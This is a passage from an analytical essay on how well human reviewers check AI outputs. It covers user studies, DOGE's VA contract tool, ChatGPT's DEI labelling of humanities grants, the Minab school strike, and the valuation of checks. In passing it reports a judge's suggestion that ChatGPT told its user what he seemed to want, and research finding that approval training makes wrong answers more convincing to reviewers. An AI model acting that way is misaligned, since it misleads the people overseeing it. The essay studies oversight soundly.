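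The result is directly relevant if the regulator uses a second AI system as a critic. In that case, the operator shouldn't include the first system's accuracy record in the critic's instructions. Hiding the record from human inspectors may also be wise, but that is a guess, since people don't usually calculate the value of each check.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation might help reviewers find errors, or it might just make a wrong answer more believable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays a log of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

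In the first study, which had no comparison group, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent hadn't found the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

In the second study, the researchers replaced the long log with shorter explanations. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text and citations, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The researchers used the displays on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable or that they could see supporting evidence.

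The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. They saw four with the original log and four with a new display that linked a checklist to the log and screenshots. Accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers.

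The new display cut the average time for people who found an error from 271 seconds to 230. It also raised average confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The study had too few participants to rule out either a real improvement or a decline in accuracy.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite extensive earlier research in which explanations often failed to improve people's decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes studies in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues always showed the AI's recommendation with an explanation, so their experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

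Explanations seem most useful when they give people something specific to compare. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment did well when they could match a figure to a cell in a table. A description of the steps an agent took doesn't allow this kind of check, because the steps can be sensible even if the agent misread a page. A list of what the system assumed and what it failed to read, such as three months of unreadable scans, would help the regulator more than an account of how it reasoned.

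Even a good checklist leaves open whether the model's search was complete. A participant in the third study described "trusting the model is doing this complete search, but I can't really check that". The regulator has the same difficulty with the claim that no report shows a death.

### How close the experiments come to the regulator's case

| Experiment | What reviewers could consult | Time for each answer | Share of AI answers that were poor |
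|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | One image | Ten seconds or no limit | Roughly half |
| Swaroop and colleagues | One set of rules and symptoms | 60 seconds recommended, or no limit | 40% |
| Beck and colleagues | One table and a list of definitions | No limit | Four of the seven that counted |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | The agent's log and the web | About five minutes | Half |

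In the experiments on images, puzzles and tables, reviewers had everything they needed on the screen. Their task was fairly similar to reading the twelve overheating reports, but much less like checking that no report shows a death, because a report that refuted that claim wouldn't be on the regulator's screen. The browser study comes closer to that check, since the missing information could be on a page the agent never opened, but its participants could at least try the task themselves. The debate experiments hid the text from the judges but included an opposing debater whose job was to find the missing passage.

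The experiments could overstate how well reviewers catch errors. When half the answers are wrong, people soon learn to be suspicious, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that they would catch a smaller share of errors if errors were rare. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than those made by a model trained on human approval. Wen and colleagues found that such training could make wrong answers more convincing to hurried reviewers.

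However, an online worker paid about two pounds has less reason to persist than an inspector who may have to answer for a death. The inspector also has hours to check the conclusion and can phone a hospital. The results justify some scepticism about quick approvals, but they don't show that a trained inspector with an afternoon and a specific thing to look for would do as badly.

### An experiment that would settle it

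A better test would give reviewers more reports than they could read. Researchers could take 20,000 reports from closed investigations, which would take one person about 333 hours to read, and have an AI system produce verdicts that each contain the regulator's three kinds of claim. Half the verdicts would contain one error, which might be a misread report among those cited, a report of a death among those set aside, or a trend distorted by miscounting one year.

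Inspectors would have two hours to accept or reject a verdict. The researchers would assign them at random to four groups, which would receive:

- the verdict alone
- the verdict and the reports it cites
- the verdict and a random sample of the discarded reports
- the verdict and a second AI system's ten best objections

A fifth group would get the cited reports and a full eight-hour day. Without this group, nobody could tell whether reviewers missed errors because they were rushed or because they lacked the evidence.

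To reliably detect a difference between catching 50% and 70% of errors, the experiment would need about 90 wrong verdicts of each kind per group. With an equal number of correct verdicts, that makes 540 sessions per group. The four two-hour groups would take about 4,300 hours in total, and the full-day group would take about another 4,300. If only one verdict in twenty were wrong, which might be more realistic, the experiment would need ten times as many hours. A sensible compromise would be to run the main comparison with frequent errors and repeat only the most successful check with rare ones.

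If inspectors who read the cited reports noticed a missing death no more often than those who saw only the verdict, supporters of showing the evidence would have to limit their claim to statements that a cited report can prove. If the full-day group caught many more errors than the two-hour group with the same reports, an agency would have evidence for postponing a decision. If a random sample or a critic's objections let hurried inspectors catch most of the errors, Green's doubts about last-minute review would apply mainly to reviewers who were given the wrong things to read.

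## Three real decisions and where their checks failed

Nobody has run that experiment, but US officials made three decisions in 2025 and 2026 that bear on the same dispute. They decided which contracts for veterans' health care to cancel, which research grants to end, and which sites in Iran to bomb. Reviewers may miss errors because they have too little time, because the data are bad, or because they have no evidence of their own to compare with the system's.

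These cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often human review works. But journalists and a court have established much about what the AI systems received, what people saw and where the correct information was.

### Contracts for veterans' health care

In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said it had 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, started there on 17 March, with less than half the time left. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. On his second day, he finished the first version of an AI tool to find contracts the VA could cancel. He labelled these contracts "munchable".

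Lavingia told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that obtained his code, that reviewing the contracts by hand in 30 days was "not possible". At an hour per contract, the job would take 76,000 hours, which is impossible for one engineer but could be done by about 430 people working full time for a month. The VA had almost 500,000 employees, including contracting experts, so time was short partly because of who was doing the work.

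The tool made two passes through each contract, according to ProPublica's analysis of its prompts. In the first, a language model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it labeled the contract munchable or not, based mainly on whether the service directly supported patient care. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or the first few pages. Other OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA had already contracted for. His instructions did not explain how VA hospitals work or which contracts the law requires.

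The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service for VA offices because internet access was several steps removed from patient care. Another contract paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, and its text calls the lifts "critical safety devices". The model marked every field for that contract "not found" and still called it "munchable", on the grounds that it had no evidence of essential medical procedures or direct clinical support.

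The verdict on the lifts rests on the absence of any sign of patient care. But the model had found no sign of anything else either, so that absence was no evidence that the contract was unnecessary.

Most of these errors would have been cheap to find. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Error | Check that would have exposed it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,100 contracts valued at $34 million each | Sort the list by value and look for repeated figures | Seconds |
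| Wrong values elsewhere in the list | Compare them with USASpending, a public database of federal spending | Perhaps a day for the whole list |
| A verdict on a contract whose fields all read "not found" | Filter out rows with missing fields | Seconds |
| Patient lifts treated as non-essential | Read the contract | Minutes |
| Internet service treated as non-essential | Ask someone who works in the office | Minutes |

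Sorting the list would have been enough to suggest an error, because 1,100 contracts at $34 million each come to more than $37 billion. Comparing the list with USASpending would have been slightly less reliable than it looks, since the model had also extracted the contract numbers needed to match the records.

Deciding whether a service is essential takes more work. But the harmful mistake here was cancelling a necessary contract, so reviewers only needed to read the contracts the tool had flagged. Spending half an hour on each of 2,000 contracts would take 1,000 hours, about a month's work for six people.

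VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz told ProPublica that the department cancels or reduces a contract only after multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. He also said it would not cancel work that provides services to veterans, or that it cannot do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia said that nobody terminated a contract without human review, and that he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He also said VA staff later corrected the wrong values, which would mean that human review worked for that error.

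It's harder to tell whether the check worked for the other contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. But the VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and many employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions, so a contract on the list could have been cancelled for some other reason.

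It is also unclear how long staff had to review Lavingia's list. Some employees told ProPublica that they had little time to defend contracts DOGE wanted to cancel, and one recalled having just a few hours. An internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. But the short deadlines and the character limit both date from before Lavingia's tool existed, so they can't explain any mistake in how people reviewed its results.

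The team seems to have tested the tool only for contracts it had missed. ProPublica found that the clarifications in the prompt related to past errors all dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought that someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. To look for contracts flagged by mistake, the team could have read a random 60 of the flagged ones. By the rule of three, that would probably have exposed an error rate of 5% or more, and at half an hour each it would have taken 30 hours.

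### Grants for the humanities

The same presidential order covered grants. In early April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives and public education. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in two lawsuits against the terminations, reconstructs the decision from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Her ruling makes this the best documented of the three cases.

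NEH staff had first reviewed the grants themselves, rating each one low, medium, high or "not applicable" for its connection to subjects the president wanted to stop funding, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government or administered a grant before.

Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to terminate among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in less than 120 characters. The court record contains about 1,160 rows of answers.

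The AI system gave the label DEI to a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with a reason that summarised the project and ended in "#DEI". It gave the same label to a plan to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, saying it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". In other cases, the question was more at fault than the answer. A project to digitise African-American newspapers arguably does relate to diversity, and a reviewer who asks whether something relates "at all" to a broad subject will often be told yes.

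McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Nobody seems to have tested this. Fox could have tested it in an hour by giving ChatGPT a definition of DEI, asking again about 50 of the grants, and then asking whether the same grants were unrelated to DEI.

The people who reviewed the answers saw little more than ChatGPT had been given. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at each grant's description, size and unspent money, but not at the applications. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received a list with a yes or no and a one-sentence reason for each grant. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons.

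People could have read all of these files, unlike a million incident reports. At a minute each, one person could have read all 1,160 descriptions in about 19 hours. At an hour each, eight people could have read 1,400 full applications in about a month. Fox and Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders on 12 March, and the first termination notices are dated 1 April, so between them they had more than ten working minutes per description. They also had access to staff who knew the programmes.

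Some of the urgency was artificial. The 30-day order was real, but on 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

Fox also had a second opinion from staff who understood the subject and had rated some of the grants "not applicable". When ChatGPT answered yes for one of those grants, the disagreement was a reason to open the application, as anyone using a second AI system as a critic would have seen, but Fox took it as a reason to add the grant to the list.

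McDonald noticed the problem from the list alone. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated reason showed no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's signature and sent them out. McDonald was close to the blameless signer Elish described, although he did let them use his name.

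More time or better evidence would not have helped McDonald, because he lacked the power to stop the terminations. A more accurate model might not have helped either. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden administration survived, mostly for archives such as the papers of George Washington. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". If officials intended to cancel about 97% of the grants, they would probably have cancelled most of them regardless of ChatGPT's output.

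On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out. She did not rule that haste or inaccuracy makes an AI review unlawful. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected that argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

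The government argued more broadly that the cuts lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced spending. It also argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in a different court. McMahon disagreed and ordered the agency to reinstate the grants, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). The day after the ruling, Collins reported that it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

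The lawsuits were also a check, but a slow one. The first plaintiffs sued on 1 May 2025, a year before the final ruling. The government at first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, none of which mentioned generative AI. After McMahon ordered it to produce more, it handed over about 3,700 further documents. The court could examine what ChatGPT had done because Fox had kept its answers in a spreadsheet. The court could also limit the damage because an earlier order had stopped the government from spending the money on something else.

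### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. UN investigators cite the local prosecutor's figures of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. Iranian state media give a higher count of 168 children and 14 adults, as CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

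The Pentagon has investigated the strike but was still withholding its report in October. According to the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main US targeting database still classified the site as military. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial satellite images found that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting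 database.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that officials reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

Central Command staff entered the site, along with other potential targets, into Palantir's Maven Smart System. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work now took minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

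Accounts differ on what the AI contributed. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

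Poor image recognition is an unlikely explanation. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Military Times. But the school was probably on a list of fixed sites that the US had built up over decades, so nobody needed Maven to recognise it as a military building.

### Many reviewers, one record

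A target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, says that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of missing an outdated classification, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. If they all relied only on the same database entry, they would miss it every time.

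The imagery should have given some of them a reason for doubt, but the reports about it are hard to reconcile. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images that old would date from around 2019, when the school's walls and play markings were already visible from space. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed the school and nobody recognised it.

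Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. It is unclear why. If they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, they made the kind of omission error associated with automation bias. The software may never have checked for these problems.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for supplying good data or spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said the function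 has already caught some anomalies. It might not have caught this mistake, because the analyst's note was in a separate system.

Another account makes it seem less likely that a bad database simply misled the reviewers. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes a July CNN report in which three sources said the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

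If CNN's sources are right, the easiest check was to re-examine the sites whose records carried a warning. How practical that was depends on how many of the 1,000 records had one. Staff could have re-examined ten sites in an afternoon, but 500 would have required a large team or a smaller first wave of strikes.

### What a check would have cost

Military Times notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have prevented the strike. He adds that people normally review targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike to confirm that they are legitimate.

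Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to look up a site on a public map, search for its name and compare a recent image with an old one. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could do in one working day. Some sites would take longer, and a search might turn up nothing about a school without a website. Still, there would have been time for the check, and a program could have done the first pass so that people only had to review the anomalies.

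Two existing safeguards might also have helped. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it here. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a campaign. The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm could have reviewed the site, but no one on Central Command's team did. The cuts under Hegseth had shrunk that team from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said such reviews had become routine, but they could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

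These checks seem to take little effort partly because we now know which target was wrong and where the missing note was. On 27 February, staff would have had to check all the targets to find the wrong one.

### People or AI

Several officials blamed people. On 11 March, The New York Times reported that officials considered new technology an unlikely cause and suspected a common human error. A week later, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the people who gather intelligence and analyse images were at fault, because they had failed either to notice the changes at the site or to add public information about the school to the database. According to NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026), a former CIA director also said he believed a human had made the decision, with AI helping on targeting.

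Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the programme that produced Maven, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also told Albergotti that people risk relying too much on what machines produce.

The officials from the internal investigation gave a different emphasis in September, listing overreliance on AI among the causes. They had more evidence than the officials who spoke within weeks of the strike, but they were also anonymous and could not share everything they knew. The two explanations are compatible, because staff who rely on software for a check it doesn't perform have made a human mistake that the software made possible. AI's role will remain in dispute at least until the Pentagon publishes what data Maven received, what it was supposed to flag and what staff believed it would flag.

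The only official findings published so far are from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September. It concluded that the US had not done all it could to confirm that the school was a military target, and called this worse than negligence. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The mission's report is not binding. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility and says it does not target civilians.

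The review after the strike has also been slow to help anyone. Cohen's sources said Central Command restricted access to interviews with those involved in the strike, which could have helped commanders still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes. By early July, nobody had ordered the in-depth intelligence assessment that usually follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the internal investigation was a substitute for that assessment, and that the investigation's findings needed further examination because the failures went back years.

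### Was time the problem?

All three decisions were made under time pressure, but more time alone would probably not have prevented the errors. With another month, Lavingia's model would still have received only part of each contract. Fox and Cavanaugh already had time to read every description. In Minab, the military had seven years to act on the analyst's note, and a reviewer with an extra day would have learned nothing by rereading the database entry. The strongest argument for blaming the deadline is that people in a hurry are less likely to look beyond that entry or to stop when they see a warning.

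Bad data is a better explanation, although the correct information existed each time, in the later pages of a contract, in a grant application and in another intelligence system. Cleaning the main database would have helped in Minab, but the VA's contracts were accurate and the AI hadn't received most of their text.

The lack of independent evidence explains the most about these failures, because in each case a person who looked at a second source could have found the error quickly. Still, McDonald recognised bad reasons without opening a single application, but needed the authority to stop the decision. The commanders in CNN's account had a warning, but needed to be willing to delay the decision.

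The regulator's position is harder in one respect, because a death that a hospital described in only one of the million reports may not appear on any website, in any public database or in a second intelligence system. But the regulator can still ask which reports the system failed to read and whether any of its figures repeat suspiciously often. The regulator can also make sure before the evening that an official who finds a problem has the power to act on it.

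## When is it worth waiting to check?

An official who can postpone a decision still has to judge whether the delay is worthwhile. If the device is burning patients, it stays on sale for as long as the checking takes. But halting sales of a safe device could leave hospitals without equipment they need.

### Putting a value on a check

A check is useful when it exposes a wrong verdict before anyone acts on it. It also has costs, because it takes time and sometimes leads people to reject a good verdict. The sum looks like this:

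value of a check = q × d × L − (1 − q) × f × R − D

Here *q* is the chance that the verdict is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check exposes a wrong verdict, and *L* is the loss avoided by not acting on a wrong verdict. The check also rejects a share *f* of correct verdicts. Each of those rejections causes a loss *R*, and the delay causes a loss *D*.

Suppose that 10% of verdicts are wrong, a check catches 60% of those, and a wrong action does 100 units of harm, on whatever scale the agency prefers. The check then prevents an average of 6 units of harm per verdict (0.1 × 0.6 × 100), before subtracting any harm from delay or from rejecting good verdicts. If it also rejects 5% of the good verdicts, or 4.5% of all verdicts, and each wrong rejection does 20 units of harm, the net benefit falls by 0.9 to 5.1. If a wrong rejection does as much harm as a wrong action, the net benefit is only 1.5,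 and a check that rejected 7% of good verdicts would do more harm than good even if it took no time.

If waiting is worthwhile until the loss from delay reaches 5.1, a regulator who loses 0.5 an hour can wait about ten hours, while a commander who loses 1 a minute can wait only five minutes.

A check is also useless if no result would change the decision, as seems to have been the case at the humanities endowment once officials had settled on "a clean slate".

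### Which check to do first

When several checks are possible, the reviewer should usually start with the one that gives the most value per minute. The catch rates below are invented and leave out wrong rejections. As before, *q* is 10% and *L* is 100.

| Check | Minutes | Share of wrong verdicts exposed | Value | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator which reports failed to load | 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 0.20 |
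| Read the thirty reports closest to describing a death | 30 | 30% | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| Read the twelve cited reports | 12 | 6% | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Read a random 1,500 discarded reports, with four readers | 375 | 30% | 3.0 | 0.008 |

The reviewer works down the list and stops when the next check would do less good per minute than the delay does harm. If the harm from delay is 0.02 a minute, the first three checks are worth doing, but the random sample is not unless it can go on after the decision.

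The value of each remaining check changes as results come in. If the phone call to the operator reveals no problem, the chance that the verdict is wrong falls from 10% to about 8%, and every later check is worth a little less. Two checks that expose the same errors are worth less together than the sum of their values in the table.

A fixed deadline can also change the order in which checks are worth doing. With exactly thirty minutes left, the regulator has time for the phone call and the twelve cited reports, which are worth at most 2.6 together, but reading the thirty closest reports instead is worth 3.0. If a colleague can make the phone call in the meantime, the regulator gets both the call and the thirty reports. The deadline limits how long the checks take on the clock, and several people working at once can often shorten that.

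### Why most alarms about rare events are false

The chance that a verdict is wrong depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the thing it reports is. Suppose that one device in 1,000 has a lethal fault, and that an AI system correctly classifies 99% of faulty devices and 99% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 devices, 100 are faulty, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 safe ones, or 999. So only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real.

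The 99% is the chance that a faulty device sets off an alarm, but people easily mistake it for the chance that an alarm is real. Still, the alarm has raised the chance of a lethal fault from 0.1% to 9%, which is enough to justify spending an afternoon on the device, though perhaps not banning it. In the formula, *q* for such an alarm is 91%, so checking it is worth far more than checking an average verdict.

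Base rates also change, which changes how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose a missile warning system gives one false alarm a year and never misses an attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000 (a guess, since nobody knows), an alarm that day has about a 1 in 275 chance of being real. In a crisis, if the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 100, an alarm from the same system has a 79% chance of being real.

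### False nuclear alarms

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. NORAD is the US–Canadian command that watches for such attacks, and its systems had treated a missile drill as a real one (UPI, 2019). American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the emergency command plane took off (Kimball, 2019). Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected a launch. NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack.

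A president might not have had eight minutes. In his memoir *From the Shadows*, which Unredacted (2012) quotes, the former CIA director Robert Gates puts the time a president had to order retaliation at three to seven minutes. He describes how a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a phone call at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were in the air. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before he phoned Carter. The assistant called back and raised the number to 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this episode to November 1979, while Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980.

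There was certainly a false alarm that June night. The number of missiles on the screens went from 2 to 0 to 200, which made operators suspicious, according to The Black Vault, a private archive of government records. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, asked NORAD what its sensors showed, and they showed nothing. Investigators later traced the fault to a failing computer chip. The warning network constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

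Three days later, according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the computers produced almost the same information again. Some bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, but this time officials dealt with the alarm at a lower level and the command plane stayed where it was.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, tells the story in *The Dead Hand*. A new satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov had no confirmation from ground radar, which could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon some minutes later. After about five minutes he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system.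 The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles took seconds and was a sensible use of base rates. But it was weaker than the American check, because an attacker might well fire a few missiles first to destroy command posts. These episodes also don't show that the same people would have recognised a real attack in time, since there has never been one.

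### When a second source helps

The American military handles such alarms with a rule called *dual phenomenology*, under which two physically different kinds of sensor should agree before anyone treats a warning as an attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while ground radars detect radio waves reflected off the missile. Sunlight on a cloud may fool an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo.

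If a second system is as accurate as the one whose alarms are real 9% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag a given safe device only once in 10,000 times. An alarm raised by both is then real 91% of the time. If the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the figure is only 16%. If it reads the same record and makes all the same mistakes, the figure stays at 9%, even though there are two alarms.

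Different sensors are not enough if their signals pass through the same faulty equipment. In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars were working properly, but errors arose in the computers and links that carried the information to the screens. The officers could find the errors because they could bypass the computers and ask the stations directly. The rule also takes time by design, as Petrov's wait for the radar shows.

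American lawmakers have proposed a version of the rule for AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that H.R. 9729, which three House members introduced in July 2026, would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) describes the requirement as a second source "not generated exclusively by AI".

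That wording would exclude a second chatbot. It might not exclude the database entry behind the strike on the school in Minab, because a person typed it. A better test would be whether the second source could have been right when the first was wrong. A recent photograph passes that test, unlike a report that someone compiled from the database.

The regulator could check the national register of deaths as a separate source, though the register may not mention the device. Calling the five hospitals that use the device most to ask whether any patient has died would take perhaps an hour, and could reveal deaths that nobody has reported.

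### Acting in a way that can be undone

The regulator doesn't have to choose between a permanent halt and doing nothing. Sales could stop for a day while staff carry out the checks. Let *p* be the chance that the device is dangerous, *h* the harm from one more day of selling a dangerous device, and *s* the cost of one day without a safe one. Suspending sales during the check is worthwhile if

p × h > (1 − p) × s

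With *p* at 10%, the harm has to be more than nine times the cost to justify a suspension. That condition is easy to meet if hospitals have a week's stock or a rival product, even if the regulator believes the device is probably safe. The suspension also removes most of the cost of delay from the earlier formula, so the regulator can use slower checks such as the random sample.

A smaller step may do nearly as well. The regulator could stop sales of only the latest batch, or warn hospitals not to leave the device charging unattended. The bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 took a step of this kind, because a crew can switch off an engine and a bomber can turn back, while nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

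Some steps only look reversible. Stopping sales does nothing for patients who already have the device implanted. News of a one-day suspension may frighten people into giving up a treatment they need, and an official who has suspended a product may be embarrassed to release it the next day. A military alert can alarm the other side, which may then raise its own. An air strike can't be undone, so a commander's only reversible choice is to delay it, by continuing to watch the site or moving the strike to a later wave. Delay is riskier when the target is a missile launcher on a truck, which may be gone the next day, than when it is a building.

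### The case for speed

Commanders' best argument against waiting is the truck that may be a launcher about to fire at a city. Spending ten minutes to confirm what it is could lead to more deaths than a mistake would. Military officers often describe combat using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's *OODA loop* (observe, orient, decide, act). Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the side that gets through the loop faster has the advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Klare. American officers also see an advantage in choosing new targets so quickly that Iran can't rebuild what it has lost.

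Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, made the fullest official case for speed to a House subcommittee in May. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he says that the Maven system and a related data platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran and cut the time for targeting "from days into seconds". He also recalls that analysts using the slower method spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Tired people miss things, so a slower decision is not necessarily more careful.

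Emergency doctors make a similar argument about strokes, with better numbers. The neurologist Jeffrey Saver estimated in 2006 that a typical large stroke destroys 1.9 million brain cells for every minute without treatment. Doctors can often treat it with a drug that dissolves the clot. But roughly one stroke in eight is a bleed, and the drug could kill those patients, so doctors scan the brain first. For most patients, American guidelines require only one blood test before the drug, for blood sugar, and let the others wait because they probably won't change the decision. This puts the checks in order of value per minute.

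Commanders could do the same, and they could probably often spare the time. The White House counted the 13,000 targets over 38 days, which is about 342 a day. Checking each for ten minutes would take 57 hours of work a day, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts. Each strike would come ten minutes later, but the campaign need not slow down if there are enough reviewers. If AI has cut the time to prepare a target from a day to a minute, a ten-minute check uses up less than 1% of the time saved.

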